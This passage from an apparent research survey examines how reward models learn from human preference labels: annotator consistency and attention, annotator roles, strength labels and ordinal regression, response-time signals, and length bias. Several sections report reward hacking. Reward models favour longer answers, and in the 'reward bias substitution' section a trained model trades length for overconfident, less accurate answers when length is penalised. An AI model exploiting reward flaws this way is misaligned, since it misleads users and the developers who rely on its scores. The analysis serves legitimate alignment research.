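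The paper also measures each annotator's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within one theme of harm, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Annotators who were more consistent than the median by this measure gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

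That figure shows that the verdict can depend on whose ratings count, but it is weaker evidence that the discarded ratings were meaningless. Requests on one theme can be mild or severe, so an annotator who gives a mild one 10 and a graphic one 90 varies more than someone who gives both 80. The measure can therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency, which might also explain why the "consistent" annotators were harsher. When the researchers simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation that these annotators were just careless.

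These were ratings of single items, and someone whose scores drift may still pick the same winner every time. But some comparison labels must be guesses, which do less harm to a learner that takes labels literally than to one that also draws conclusions from what annotators leave out. Suppose people with an opinion choose answer A 80% of the time, and 30% of annotators have no opinion and pick at random. A then wins 71% of comparisons, and its lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The literal learner underestimates the lead but still ranks A first. If the guessers also write a word or two to justify their choice, a learner that swaps unmentioned features will treat their omissions as judgements, though they made none.

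### A difference nobody noticed

An annotator can also have a firm preference and fail to apply it, because the difference that matters is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In Xing's model, the chance of choosing the first answer is

$$P = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the annotator would judge that answer to be after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the difference gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format.

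With no default tendency, an annotator has a 57% chance of choosing the better answer both when a small difference gets full attention ($\Delta = 0.3$, $\beta = 1$) and when a difference ten times as large gets a tenth of the attention. A Bradley–Terry learner gives both pairs a score difference of 0.3. Collecting more labels will not separate them, because annotators choose the better answer equally often in both cases. Xing proves more generally that any proposed values and levels of attention can fit the observed choices exactly, given some set of default tendencies.

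A learner needs many more labels from inattentive people, even when it is given their level of attentiveness. Suppose one answer is better by 1 point, and the learner must identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, it needs at least 4 labels if $\beta = 1$ and at least 325 if $\beta = 0.1$.

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Most annotators choose correctly in each comparison, but C's faults are obvious beside B and hard to see beside A. Annotators might then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to both B and C, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

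When preferences fit a single scale, the log odds must add up to zero around any such loop of comparisons. Xing tested this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models. A single scale could not represent 4.2% of the pattern, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone ($p = 0.008$). The excess was largest for coding questions, where quality may take more effort to judge. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters can also make these sums nonzero, so the result is consistent with limited attention but does not establish it. The departure was small, and a single scale still described these votes well.

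Regardless of that test, pragmatic reading is difficult when an annotator may have missed a feature. A hearer can infer "not all" from "some" only if the speaker knows whether all do, and an annotator who never noticed a feature is like a speaker who doesn't know. An annotator taken in by the evasive reply about the phone might write that it was friendly and detailed without mentioning whether it was misleading. A learner that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant would conclude that this annotator didn't care whether the reply misled the shopper, when the annotator would probably have been annoyed to find out that it did. The remedy is to point out the difference and ask again, because if the label changes, the feature mattered to the annotator even before they noticed it.

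### Following the guidelines

The third explanation is that the annotator was following instructions, such as the HelpSteer2-Preference rule that favours the shorter of two equal answers. Whether a learner should look for further meaning in such a label depends on the annotator's role, and Coyne distinguishes three roles.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. If annotators have this role, the developer is the speaker and the annotator is a deputy. When nothing is said about length, the question is then whether the designers would have cared about it, and the developer can answer that without a theory of what annotators imply. An inference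 from silence is acceptable as a guess at what the designers want, and they can overrule it.

Annotators may instead supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category, because the company let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. A learner may then infer whatever the labels reliably indicate, whether or not anyone meant to communicate it, but this requires evidence that the inference is reliable. If annotators never mention length but still favour longer answers when nothing else differs, their silence is not evidence that length doesn't matter to them.

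How a learner should treat annotators' labels also depends on the question being asked. On a question of fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, expertise counts and disagreement is mostly error. On a question such as whether a joke offends people, the developer wants to measure the split in opinion. A learner that discounted the minority's labels by inferring reasons for them would lose that information.

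The third role is authority, in which people's choices count because of who they are, as votes do. Coyne thinks this suits politically controversial questions, and compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator has no such authority, but a group might if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by their choices. Few paid annotation projects come close to meeting these conditions. In those that do, inferring anything beyond the label is hardest to justify. An official who counts ballots does not infer how voters would have decided a question that was not on the ballot, even if the official could predict it well.

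Coyne assigns these roles mainly from what developers have published, and some of the papers fit all three. An outsider therefore can't tell how much a learner may infer from a given dataset, and a developer can drift between roles. A developer that removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff, then presents the remaining labels as the public's view, has mixed extension with authority, which Coyne considers flatly inconsistent. Coyne worries that the annotators then seem responsible for the model's behaviour even though the developer has kept most of the control.

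### Putting words in an annotator's mouth

An inference from silence can also shift responsibility from the developer to the annotators. Suppose a learner concludes that length is irrelevant because few annotators mentioned it. The developer may use this conclusion to predict labels, and judge it by how well it predicts. But a developer who announces that annotators consider length irrelevant is attributing to them a claim they never made, and which came from the developer's own choice of learning rule.

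In conversation, speakers can cancel an implicature, which protects them from hearers who read too much into their words. An annotator who leaves a comment box empty usually has no later chance to add "but length mattered too", and doesn't know that anyone has drawn a conclusion to cancel. It is unfair to treat annotators as speakers and hold them to an implied view that they had no chance to cancel.

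The developer can show annotators a sample of the learner's inferences and let them reject the wrong ones. After someone has labelled a pair and explained the choice, the screen might show the question, "You did not mention length. Did it affect your choice?" If annotators reject 30 of 200 such inferences, the error rate is probably between 11% and 21%, and the developer can decide whether to keep the learning rule.

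The question may lead annotators to think that length ought to matter, as Schwarz's work on surveys would predict. To measure this effect, the developer could ask the same question about some pairs in which both answers are equally long. Length cannot have decided those choices, so annotators who say it did are responding to the question. The developer can use the number of such annotators to judge how far to discount the other rejections.

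## What "slightly better" and "much better" tell a reward model

Strength labels are the clearest case for a quantity inference, because the stronger option the annotator didn't choose is known. Suppose an annotator can mark the preferred answer "better" or "much better". "Better" is true whether the gap in quality is small or large, while "much better" is true only if it is large. The learner's prior gives a small gap and a large gap equal probability.

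A literal listener who hears "better" learns nothing about the size of the gap, and still gives 50% to a small one. An annotator who wants to inform this listener must press "better" when the gap is small. When it is large, "much better" would raise the listener's belief in a large gap to 100%, while "better" would leave it at 50%. In the rational speech act model, with $\alpha = 1$ and equal effort, the annotator therefore presses "much better" two times in three. A pragmatic listener who hears "better" calculates

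$$P(\text{small} \mid \text{"better"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac13} = 0.75.$$

The extra 25 points come entirely from the assumption about how the annotator uses the "much better" button. If an annotator never presses it, out of caution or habit, the right figure is still 50%.

### When the guidelines already exclude a large gap

Grice's cancellation test shows whether this inference is an implicature. With the two buttons above, an annotator could press "better" and add "in fact, much better" without contradiction. Adding that comment to a "slightly better" label on the HelpSteer2-Preference scale would contradict the label, because the scale defines "slightly better" as a minor difference. Even without guidelines, "slightly" rules out a large gap in ordinary English, so a plain "better" is the best candidate for an implicature.

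The guidelines for a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), define the strength of a preference by the difference between two ratings. Annotators rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A difference of 0 or 1 makes the winner "slightly better", 1 or 2 makes it "better", and 2 or more makes it "much better". These ranges overlap, so an annotator who sees a difference of 2 can choose between "better" and "much better".

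"Better" gives a pragmatic listener little reason to infer a difference of 1 rather than 2. If all differences from 0 to 4 are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "better" gives 45% to a difference of 1 and 55% to a difference of 2. "Much better" also covers 3 and 4, so "better" is the more informative way to report a difference of 2.

Developers who collect such ratings can check them directly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the overall preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. In 58% of the slight preferences, the ratings differed by one point. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so the comparisons captured distinctions that the ratings missed.

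### Turning strength into scores

Some developers collect strength labels but make little use of them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

Others adjust the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. Let $d$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common adjustments:

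- A margin $m$, larger for stronger labels, which the chosen answer has to clear: $-\log \sigma(d - m)$.
- A weight $m$, which makes stronger labels count for more: $-m \log \sigma(d)$.
- A probability $p$, which treats the label as less than certain: $-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$.

Developers choose the values of $m$ and $p$. Typical choices are a margin or weight of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for the strongest label, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95. If the chosen answer is already ahead by 1, each loss pushes the scores further apart with the following force:

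| Loss | "Slightly better" | Strongest label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The meaning of "slightly better" also depends on the loss. With a margin or a weight, a wider score gap $d$ always lowers the loss, so the label in effect means "at least slightly better". With a target probability of 0.75, the label means "slightly better and no more", because the loss is lowest when $d$ is about 1.1 and training shrinks any larger gap.

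Using strength this way has brought modest gains. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on HelpSteer2-Preference and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known winner. The models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. But for each model, the researchers reported the saved version that scored highest on RewardBench itself, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

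### Learning the boundaries

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these adjustments comes from a model of how people choose a strength label. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of score differences into bands, one for each label, and learns the boundaries between bands together with the scores. If $d$ is now the score of A minus the score of B, and $\zeta_k$ is the lower boundary of level $k$, the chance that an annotator prefers A at that level is

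$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - d) - \sigma(\zeta_k - d).$$

For the top level, the first term is 1. Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. If A is ahead by 1, the chance of "slightly better" is 24%. If A is ahead by 3, that chance falls to 11%, and the chance of "much better" is 50%. A "slightly better" label is therefore evidence against a large gap. The learner can get the upper limit that a quantity inference would give from how often people choose each label, without having to assume that anyone is trying to inform it.

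The boundaries need a penalty to keep them from growing without limit. If every pair already falls in the right band, doubling all the scores and boundaries lowers the loss without changing which label the model predicts for any pair.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best version, which uses the same boundaries whichever answer wins, beat all three hand-made adjustments in 7 of the 12 comparisons, a less consistent advantage than their summary suggests.

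They also tested how well a model could predict the strength labels of 448 new pairs. The ordinal model predicted the exact level for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. Models trained with the older losses, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at best 16.1% and 48.7%. A model that always predicted "no difference" would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, and within one level for about 55%. The ordinal model therefore learned something about strength, while the older models did worse than this constant guess.

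### "Slightly better" as a share of the population

Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructions give annotators a number for each label. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think this answer is better, and "slightly worse" that 25% do. A developer could then use these numbers as the probabilities in the loss. They suit the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a share of choices. A 75% share corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

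The method assumes that labels are right on average, even if individual annotators are wrong. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and the buttons stand for 0%, 50% and 100%. The labels would average 80% if, for example, annotators pressed the middle button 40% of the time and the button for A the rest of the time. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that finer scales help a reward model learn from limited data. But averaging cannot remove an error that annotators share, such as a false belief about what most users want.

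The definition also changes what strength means. Suppose two answers are identical except that one misspells a word. Almost everyone would prefer the correct one, so it deserves the strongest label if strength measures the share of people who prefer an answer. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, it is only slightly better because the difference is minor. Now suppose three-quarters of people love a joke and the rest find it offensive. By population share, the joke is "slightly better" than a bland alternative, though hardly anyone thinks the difference is slight. A learner that applied one definition to labels made under the other would get both cases wrong, even if the annotators had followed their instructions carefully.

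### Whether strong judgements are more reliable

If strength labels carry information, people should change their minds less often about answers they called "much better" than about those they called "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a small scale. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

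The participants preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first labelled "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction but uncertain. A 95% confidence interval that treats the judgements as independent runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because only ten people took part. The test did not measure whether people chose the same strength of preference again.

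The researchers nonetheless used only the "much better" labels to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs with a preferred answer. A "slightly better" label that people repeat 59% of the time still carries some information, since pressing one of the study's five buttons at random would repeat the preference only 40% of the time. Keeping these labels but giving them less weight would have preserved that information.

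Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran a larger check in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They took pairs from HelpSteer3, hid one annotator's label at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. Across 7,165 hidden labels, the hidden label matched the others' choice of winner 96.35% of the time when their average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5 on a three-point scale, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

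The perfect scores follow from how Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3. Its labels run from −3 to 3 with no zero. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, they kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs in which these were more than two points apart, so a pair can have labels of −1 and 1 but not −1 and 2. If two annotators average more than 1.5 in favour of an answer, at least one of them chose 2 or 3, so the filtering would have removed either any vote for the other answer or the whole pair. The audit's totals are consistent with a file that has exactly three labels for each pair it used. Its comparison could have shown no difference in reliability, but not that weaker labels were more reliable. A fair test would need the unfiltered labels.

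Khorasani and colleagues themselves note that the audit also does not show that the labels measure confidence, or that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". A developer who uses margins of 1, 2 and 3 assumes that these steps are equal.

An annotator might press "much better" because one answer is far more useful, or because it is only a little more useful but the annotator has no doubt that it is. The label does not separate these cases, much as choices alone could not separate close differences from hidden ones in Xing's model. A developer who wants the reward model to reflect how much an improvement is worth needs to know which reason applied.

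### Strength from response times and agreement

Reward models can also learn preference strength from signals that annotators give unintentionally, such as response time. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are generally faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares each person's response times only with that person's other times.

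Their method ranks an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the differences in ranked order, each calculated as the winner's score minus the loser's, the model maximises the probability

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{d_j}}{e^{d_j} + \dots + e^{d_n} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no difference in score, which always ranks last. Including it keeps the winners' scores above the losers'. With a single comparison, the formula becomes $\sigma(d_1)$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The formula uses only the order of the comparisons, so the learner doesn't need to know how many points of score one second corresponds to.

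A fast response is a sign of a strong preference in the way that spots are a sign of measles. It isn't a message, because the annotator doesn't answer quickly in order to tell the learner anything. If annotators learned that the developer was reading their response times, they might answer quickly to make a point. Their speed could then be a message, but it would be a less reliable sign of anything they didn't mean to convey.

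In simulations where the association held, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the accuracy of the ordinary method with 61% to 83% of the data. They then tried three measures of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because they included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions. Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary method. Ranking them by each annotator's stated strength, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.414$).

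Stated strength, the only measure that annotators deliberately reported, therefore helped less than agreement, which no single annotator could have meant to communicate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated strength, because agreement draws on four people's judgements. There were also only two strength labels, so many comparisons were tied and the method could not rank them against each other. Still, these results give a developer more reason to collect several opinions on each pair than to look for hidden meaning in one person's choice of "slight".

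### How different people use the scale

Some people may call any clear advantage "much better", while others save the label for cases where the other answer is very bad. There is little direct evidence about individuals, but groups of annotators differ. In HelpSteer3, the General, STEM and Code labels cluster around "better" for one answer or the other, while the Multilingual labels cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual questions were easier.

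Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern:

| Labels | Vendor | Source of questions | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, General and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", for either answer |
| HelpSteer3, Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better", for either answer |
| HelpSteer3, Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | No difference |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | No difference |

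The Code labels and the HelpSteer2-Preference labels came from the same vendor and the same source of questions, but their distributions differ. The subject, the guidelines and the models that wrote the answers also changed, so the data cannot show how much of the difference comes from how people used the scale.

Ordinal regression still works well if all annotators shift their labels in the same way. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 before, because the boundaries between levels moved too. But the model uses one set of boundaries for all annotators. If half of them are cautious and half are bold, the boundaries will fall somewhere in between and fit neither group well.

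Giving each annotator separate boundaries would require many labels from each person. HelpSteer3 averages about 19 per person, with about 121,000 labels after filtering from more than 6,400 people. Ranking within each person's labels, as ResponseRank does, needs fewer labels per person. An annotator who never presses "much better" provides fewer rankings, but their caution does not make their preferences look weaker than other people's.

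Averaging labels before training removes even this option. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie button, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage annotators from staying neutral, yet 22% of its final labels are zero. If two annotators call A slightly better and one calls B slightly better, the average rounds to zero. An ordinal model trained on that label treats it as a judgement that the answers are about equal, although none of the three annotators judged them that way.

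A developer could measure differences in scale use by having every annotator label the same 30 pairs. If one annotator chose "much better" for 15 pairs and another for only three, the gap could not be due to differences in the pairs they saw. The first annotator might still care more about the differences between the answers. Asking both annotators what would have made a "better" answer "much better" would help show whether they disagree about the answers or about what the labels mean.

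## Whether a preference for longer answers is a standard or a bias

A strength label records how much an annotator prefers one answer but not why, and the reason matters when the preferred answer is longer. Language models often break Grice's maxim of quantity by giving more information than needed. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify turns in real conversations, and it classified 45% of the AI assistants' turns as "overresponses", which include more than the user reasonably asked for. The figure was 5% in a dataset where people played the assistant, though the tasks were different.

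An annotator who chooses a longer answer may be applying the maxim of quantity, because the extra text met a real need. They may instead have assumed from its length, without checking, that the answer was complete. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators make this assumption unconsciously, but does not test the claim. Or the extra text may have drawn the annotator's limited attention without adding anything.

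A reward model should learn the preference in the first case and ignore it in the last. The middle case is harder because length may be a fairly good sign of completeness in the answers annotators compare, but it stops being one when a language model learns to write longer answers without adding content.

### A slight preference becomes a strong one

Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the improvement that existing reward models brought, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues recount in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.53 for an ordinary reward model, even though its training data had no explicit preference for length.

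People slightly prefer longer answers. They chose the longer one in 58% of the test pairs that Zhao, Cai and colleagues took from Anthropic's data for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). Reward models can prefer longer answers much more strongly. Bu, Huo and colleagues trained one on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, for *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). Their error rates imply that people chose the longer answer in roughly 59% of pairs, while the reward model scored it higher in about 74%. Even when people had chosen the shorter answer, the model favoured the longer one 64% of the time.

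Suppose the longer answer wins 58% of comparisons, and nothing else about the answers predicts the labels. A Bradley–Terry reward model will then score longer answers $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32, higher. This difference reproduces the 58% win rate, but it also ranks the longer answer first in every pair. A language model trained to maximize the score will tend to write longer answers every time, even though labelers preferred them in only 58% of comparisons.

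### Wordy solutions to school mathematics

One way to isolate length is to vary it while keeping the answer correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with more explanation but the same answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

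Fein and colleagues counted how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length made no difference, the concise and wordy versions would win equally often:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins | Wordy solution wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
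| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It favoured the wordy solutions because they were long, which an ordinary accuracy test would have counted as success. The developers of the four newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and these models had the opposite problem, often scoring a wrong solution above a wordy correct one.

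To make the correction in the last column, Fein and colleagues found the average difference between the reward model's internal representations of wordy and concise solutions, and removed that component before the model calculated a score. This brought the newer models' results closer to those on concise solutions and removed DeBERTa's apparent skill.

It is reasonable to give a lower score for padding, since padding violates the maxim of quantity, but it is a mistake to penalize padding more than a wrong answer. Some of the rewrites may also have contained new errors or awkward passages that deserved a lower score.

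The four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. A reward model that penalised padding in arithmetic answers and rewarded detail elsewhere would produce this pattern, but so would a model with no such standard if the longer answers in that benchmark happened to be better.

### How a length correction works

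The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character, commonly 0.001 points. Huang and colleagues estimate the amount from the reward model's own scores. They assume that a score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they take many scored answers and fit a smooth curve, $\hat r(c)$, to the average score at each length $c$. The corrected difference between two answers is

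$$\hat\Delta = (r_1 - r_2) - \big(\hat r(c_1) - \hat r(c_2)\big).$$

Suppose an answer of 1,100 characters scores 1.6 and one of 100 characters scores 1.0. If answers of those lengths score 1.4 and 0.5 on average, the longer answer's expected lead from length alone is 0.9. Its actual lead is 0.6, so the corrected difference is −0.3, which favours the shorter answer. The fixed penalty would also favour it, by 0.4.

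The correction raised scores on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. It assumes that, averaged over the dataset, longer answers are no better than shorter ones. In effect, it treats any general preference annotators have for length as an error. If they chose longer answers because those answers were more useful, the correction removes part of their judgment of usefulness.

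The correction also penalises length at the same rate on every question. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this when a developer generates 64 answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. Across all the answers to a set of general prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But the developer chooses among answers to the same question, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The corrected scores now mostly favoured shorter answers.

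On school mathematics, the correction made the scores of the four newer models favour longer solutions more strongly. One possible reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the correction offset an apparent length penalty that was actually an effect of difficulty. The share of correct solutions selected by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other models' shares changed by less than one percentage point.

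### A line for one question and a page for another

An answer to "What is the capital of France?" needs only a line, but an answer to "My landlord has kept my deposit. How do I get it back?" probably needs a page, because the tenant has to know what to write, what evidence to collect and where to go if the landlord refuses. Given the same scores, the correction above would treat a pair of answers of 100 and 1,100 characters the same way whichever question they answered.

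Bu and colleagues let the value of length depend on the prompt instead:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Training pushes $q$ to be uncorrelated with length and $\ell$ to be strongly correlated with it, and the weight $w$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose that for both questions $q$ is 0.1 higher for the short answer and $\ell$ is 1 higher for the long one. If the weight is 0 for the question about France, the short answer scores 0.1 higher overall. If the weight is 0.5 for the question about the deposit, the long answer scores 0.4 higher.

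They compared this method with two blunter ones on WebGPT. One balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data, and the other separated out the length score and discarded it:

| Reward model | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 19% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 37% | 44% | 59.1% |
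| Length score discarded | 39% | 45% | 57.9% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 47% | 30% | 63.2% |

Both blunt methods more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these prompts "length-sensitive" and conclude that the methods suppressed a legitimate preference. But they sorted the pairs by which answer people chose, not by what the question required. Any reward model that stops favouring length will do worse on pairs where the longer answer won, even if annotators chose it for a bad reason. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy with their own correction and took it as a sign that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut.

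Language models trained with the ordinary reward model gave answers averaging 261 tokens, compared with 125 for the balanced one and 228 for the prompt-weighted one. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the model trained with prompt weights to the ordinary one by 37% to 28%, with the rest ties. Since the preferred model's answers were shorter on average, a general bias towards length does not explain this result. GPT-4o also preferred the ordinary model to the balanced one by 45% to 25%, but that result is less informative because language models used as judges often favour longer answers.

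If the weight on length is positive for the deposit question, a reward model can still keep scoring longer answers higher after the tenant has everything they need. Grice's maxim of quantity, by contrast, requires an estimate of how much information is enough.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

A penalty on length removes words whether or not they carry information. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times:

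| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, the model gave shorter answers and stated more confidence, but was right less often on open-ended questions. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", because the model switches from exploiting one flaw in the reward to exploiting another during training.

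Their explanation is that hedging takes up words, and that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. The second part has good support. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, reward models ranked those answers above wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. A rule meant to enforce Grice's maxim of quantity may therefore have undermined his maxim of quality, since a hedge indicates how much evidence supports a claim.

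The fall in accuracy is better established than its cause. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward for confidence caused the fall, and stated confidence rose by only four points. They used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and their 41% accuracy estimate has a wide interval (29% to 52%).

They also prove that a developer cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removes a bias or moves the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, the developer has to train or select with the corrected reward and check what else changed. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out that the problem had moved elsewhere.

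### Measuring what goes beyond enough

For some questions, people can agree on how much is enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that each have a short, sufficient reference answer. Sixty are empty or unclear messages that call for a brief reply or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command. The score for an answer is its excess length in characters,

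$$\max(0,\ L - B),$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer and $B$ that of the reference. If the reference is "Paris", then "The capital of France is Paris." scores 26, and the answer that adds the date and the Eiffel Tower scores 51. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models. The least wordy was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, with an overall score of 23, compared with 51 for GPT-4 and 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21 across 57 models). Wordiness also depended on the kind of prompt. GPT-5.2 had a median excess of 21 characters on coding requests but 190 on unclear messages, where a short clarifying question would have been enough.

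The benchmark therefore shows that current training does not reliably teach models to follow the second half of the quantity maxim, not to say more than is needed. It does not show that annotators caused the excess or that readers minded it. The benchmark penalizes a full sentence about Paris, though that is hardly a fault. The reference answers came from the researchers' own review. The researchers have planned but not yet built a control set of prompts that call for detail, so a model could currently score well by being too brief on everything.

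### Telling a standard from a bias

If annotators choose longer answers because they apply a standard of quantity, their preference should change with what the reader needs. A bias would persist when the extra text has no use. Three changes to a comparison would help separate the explanations:

| Why annotators chose the longer answer | Extra text is padding | Extra text is padding and marked as such | Reader needs only a line |
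|---|---|---|---|
| It met a need | Preference disappears | Preference disappears | Preference reverses |
| Length seemed a sign of completeness | Preference persists | Preference disappears | Preference weakens |
| Length drew attention | Preference persists | Preference persists | Preference persists |

Fein and colleagues ran a version of the padding test on reward models, so their results cannot show what annotators would choose. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* builds pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths and uses them to train reward models. Such pairs would also suit a test on annotators.

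The evidence on how the prompt affects the preference for length is observational. Bu and colleagues found that the correlation between length and people's ratings varied across online forums about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. This is consistent with people applying a standard for length that depends on the question, but the answers also differed between forums, and long legal answers may have been better for reasons other than their length.

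In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, judges who learned more about the asker cited length less often. This is close to an experiment that varies the stated reader, but the added context covered many kinds of need, so the study did not isolate how much detail the reader wanted.

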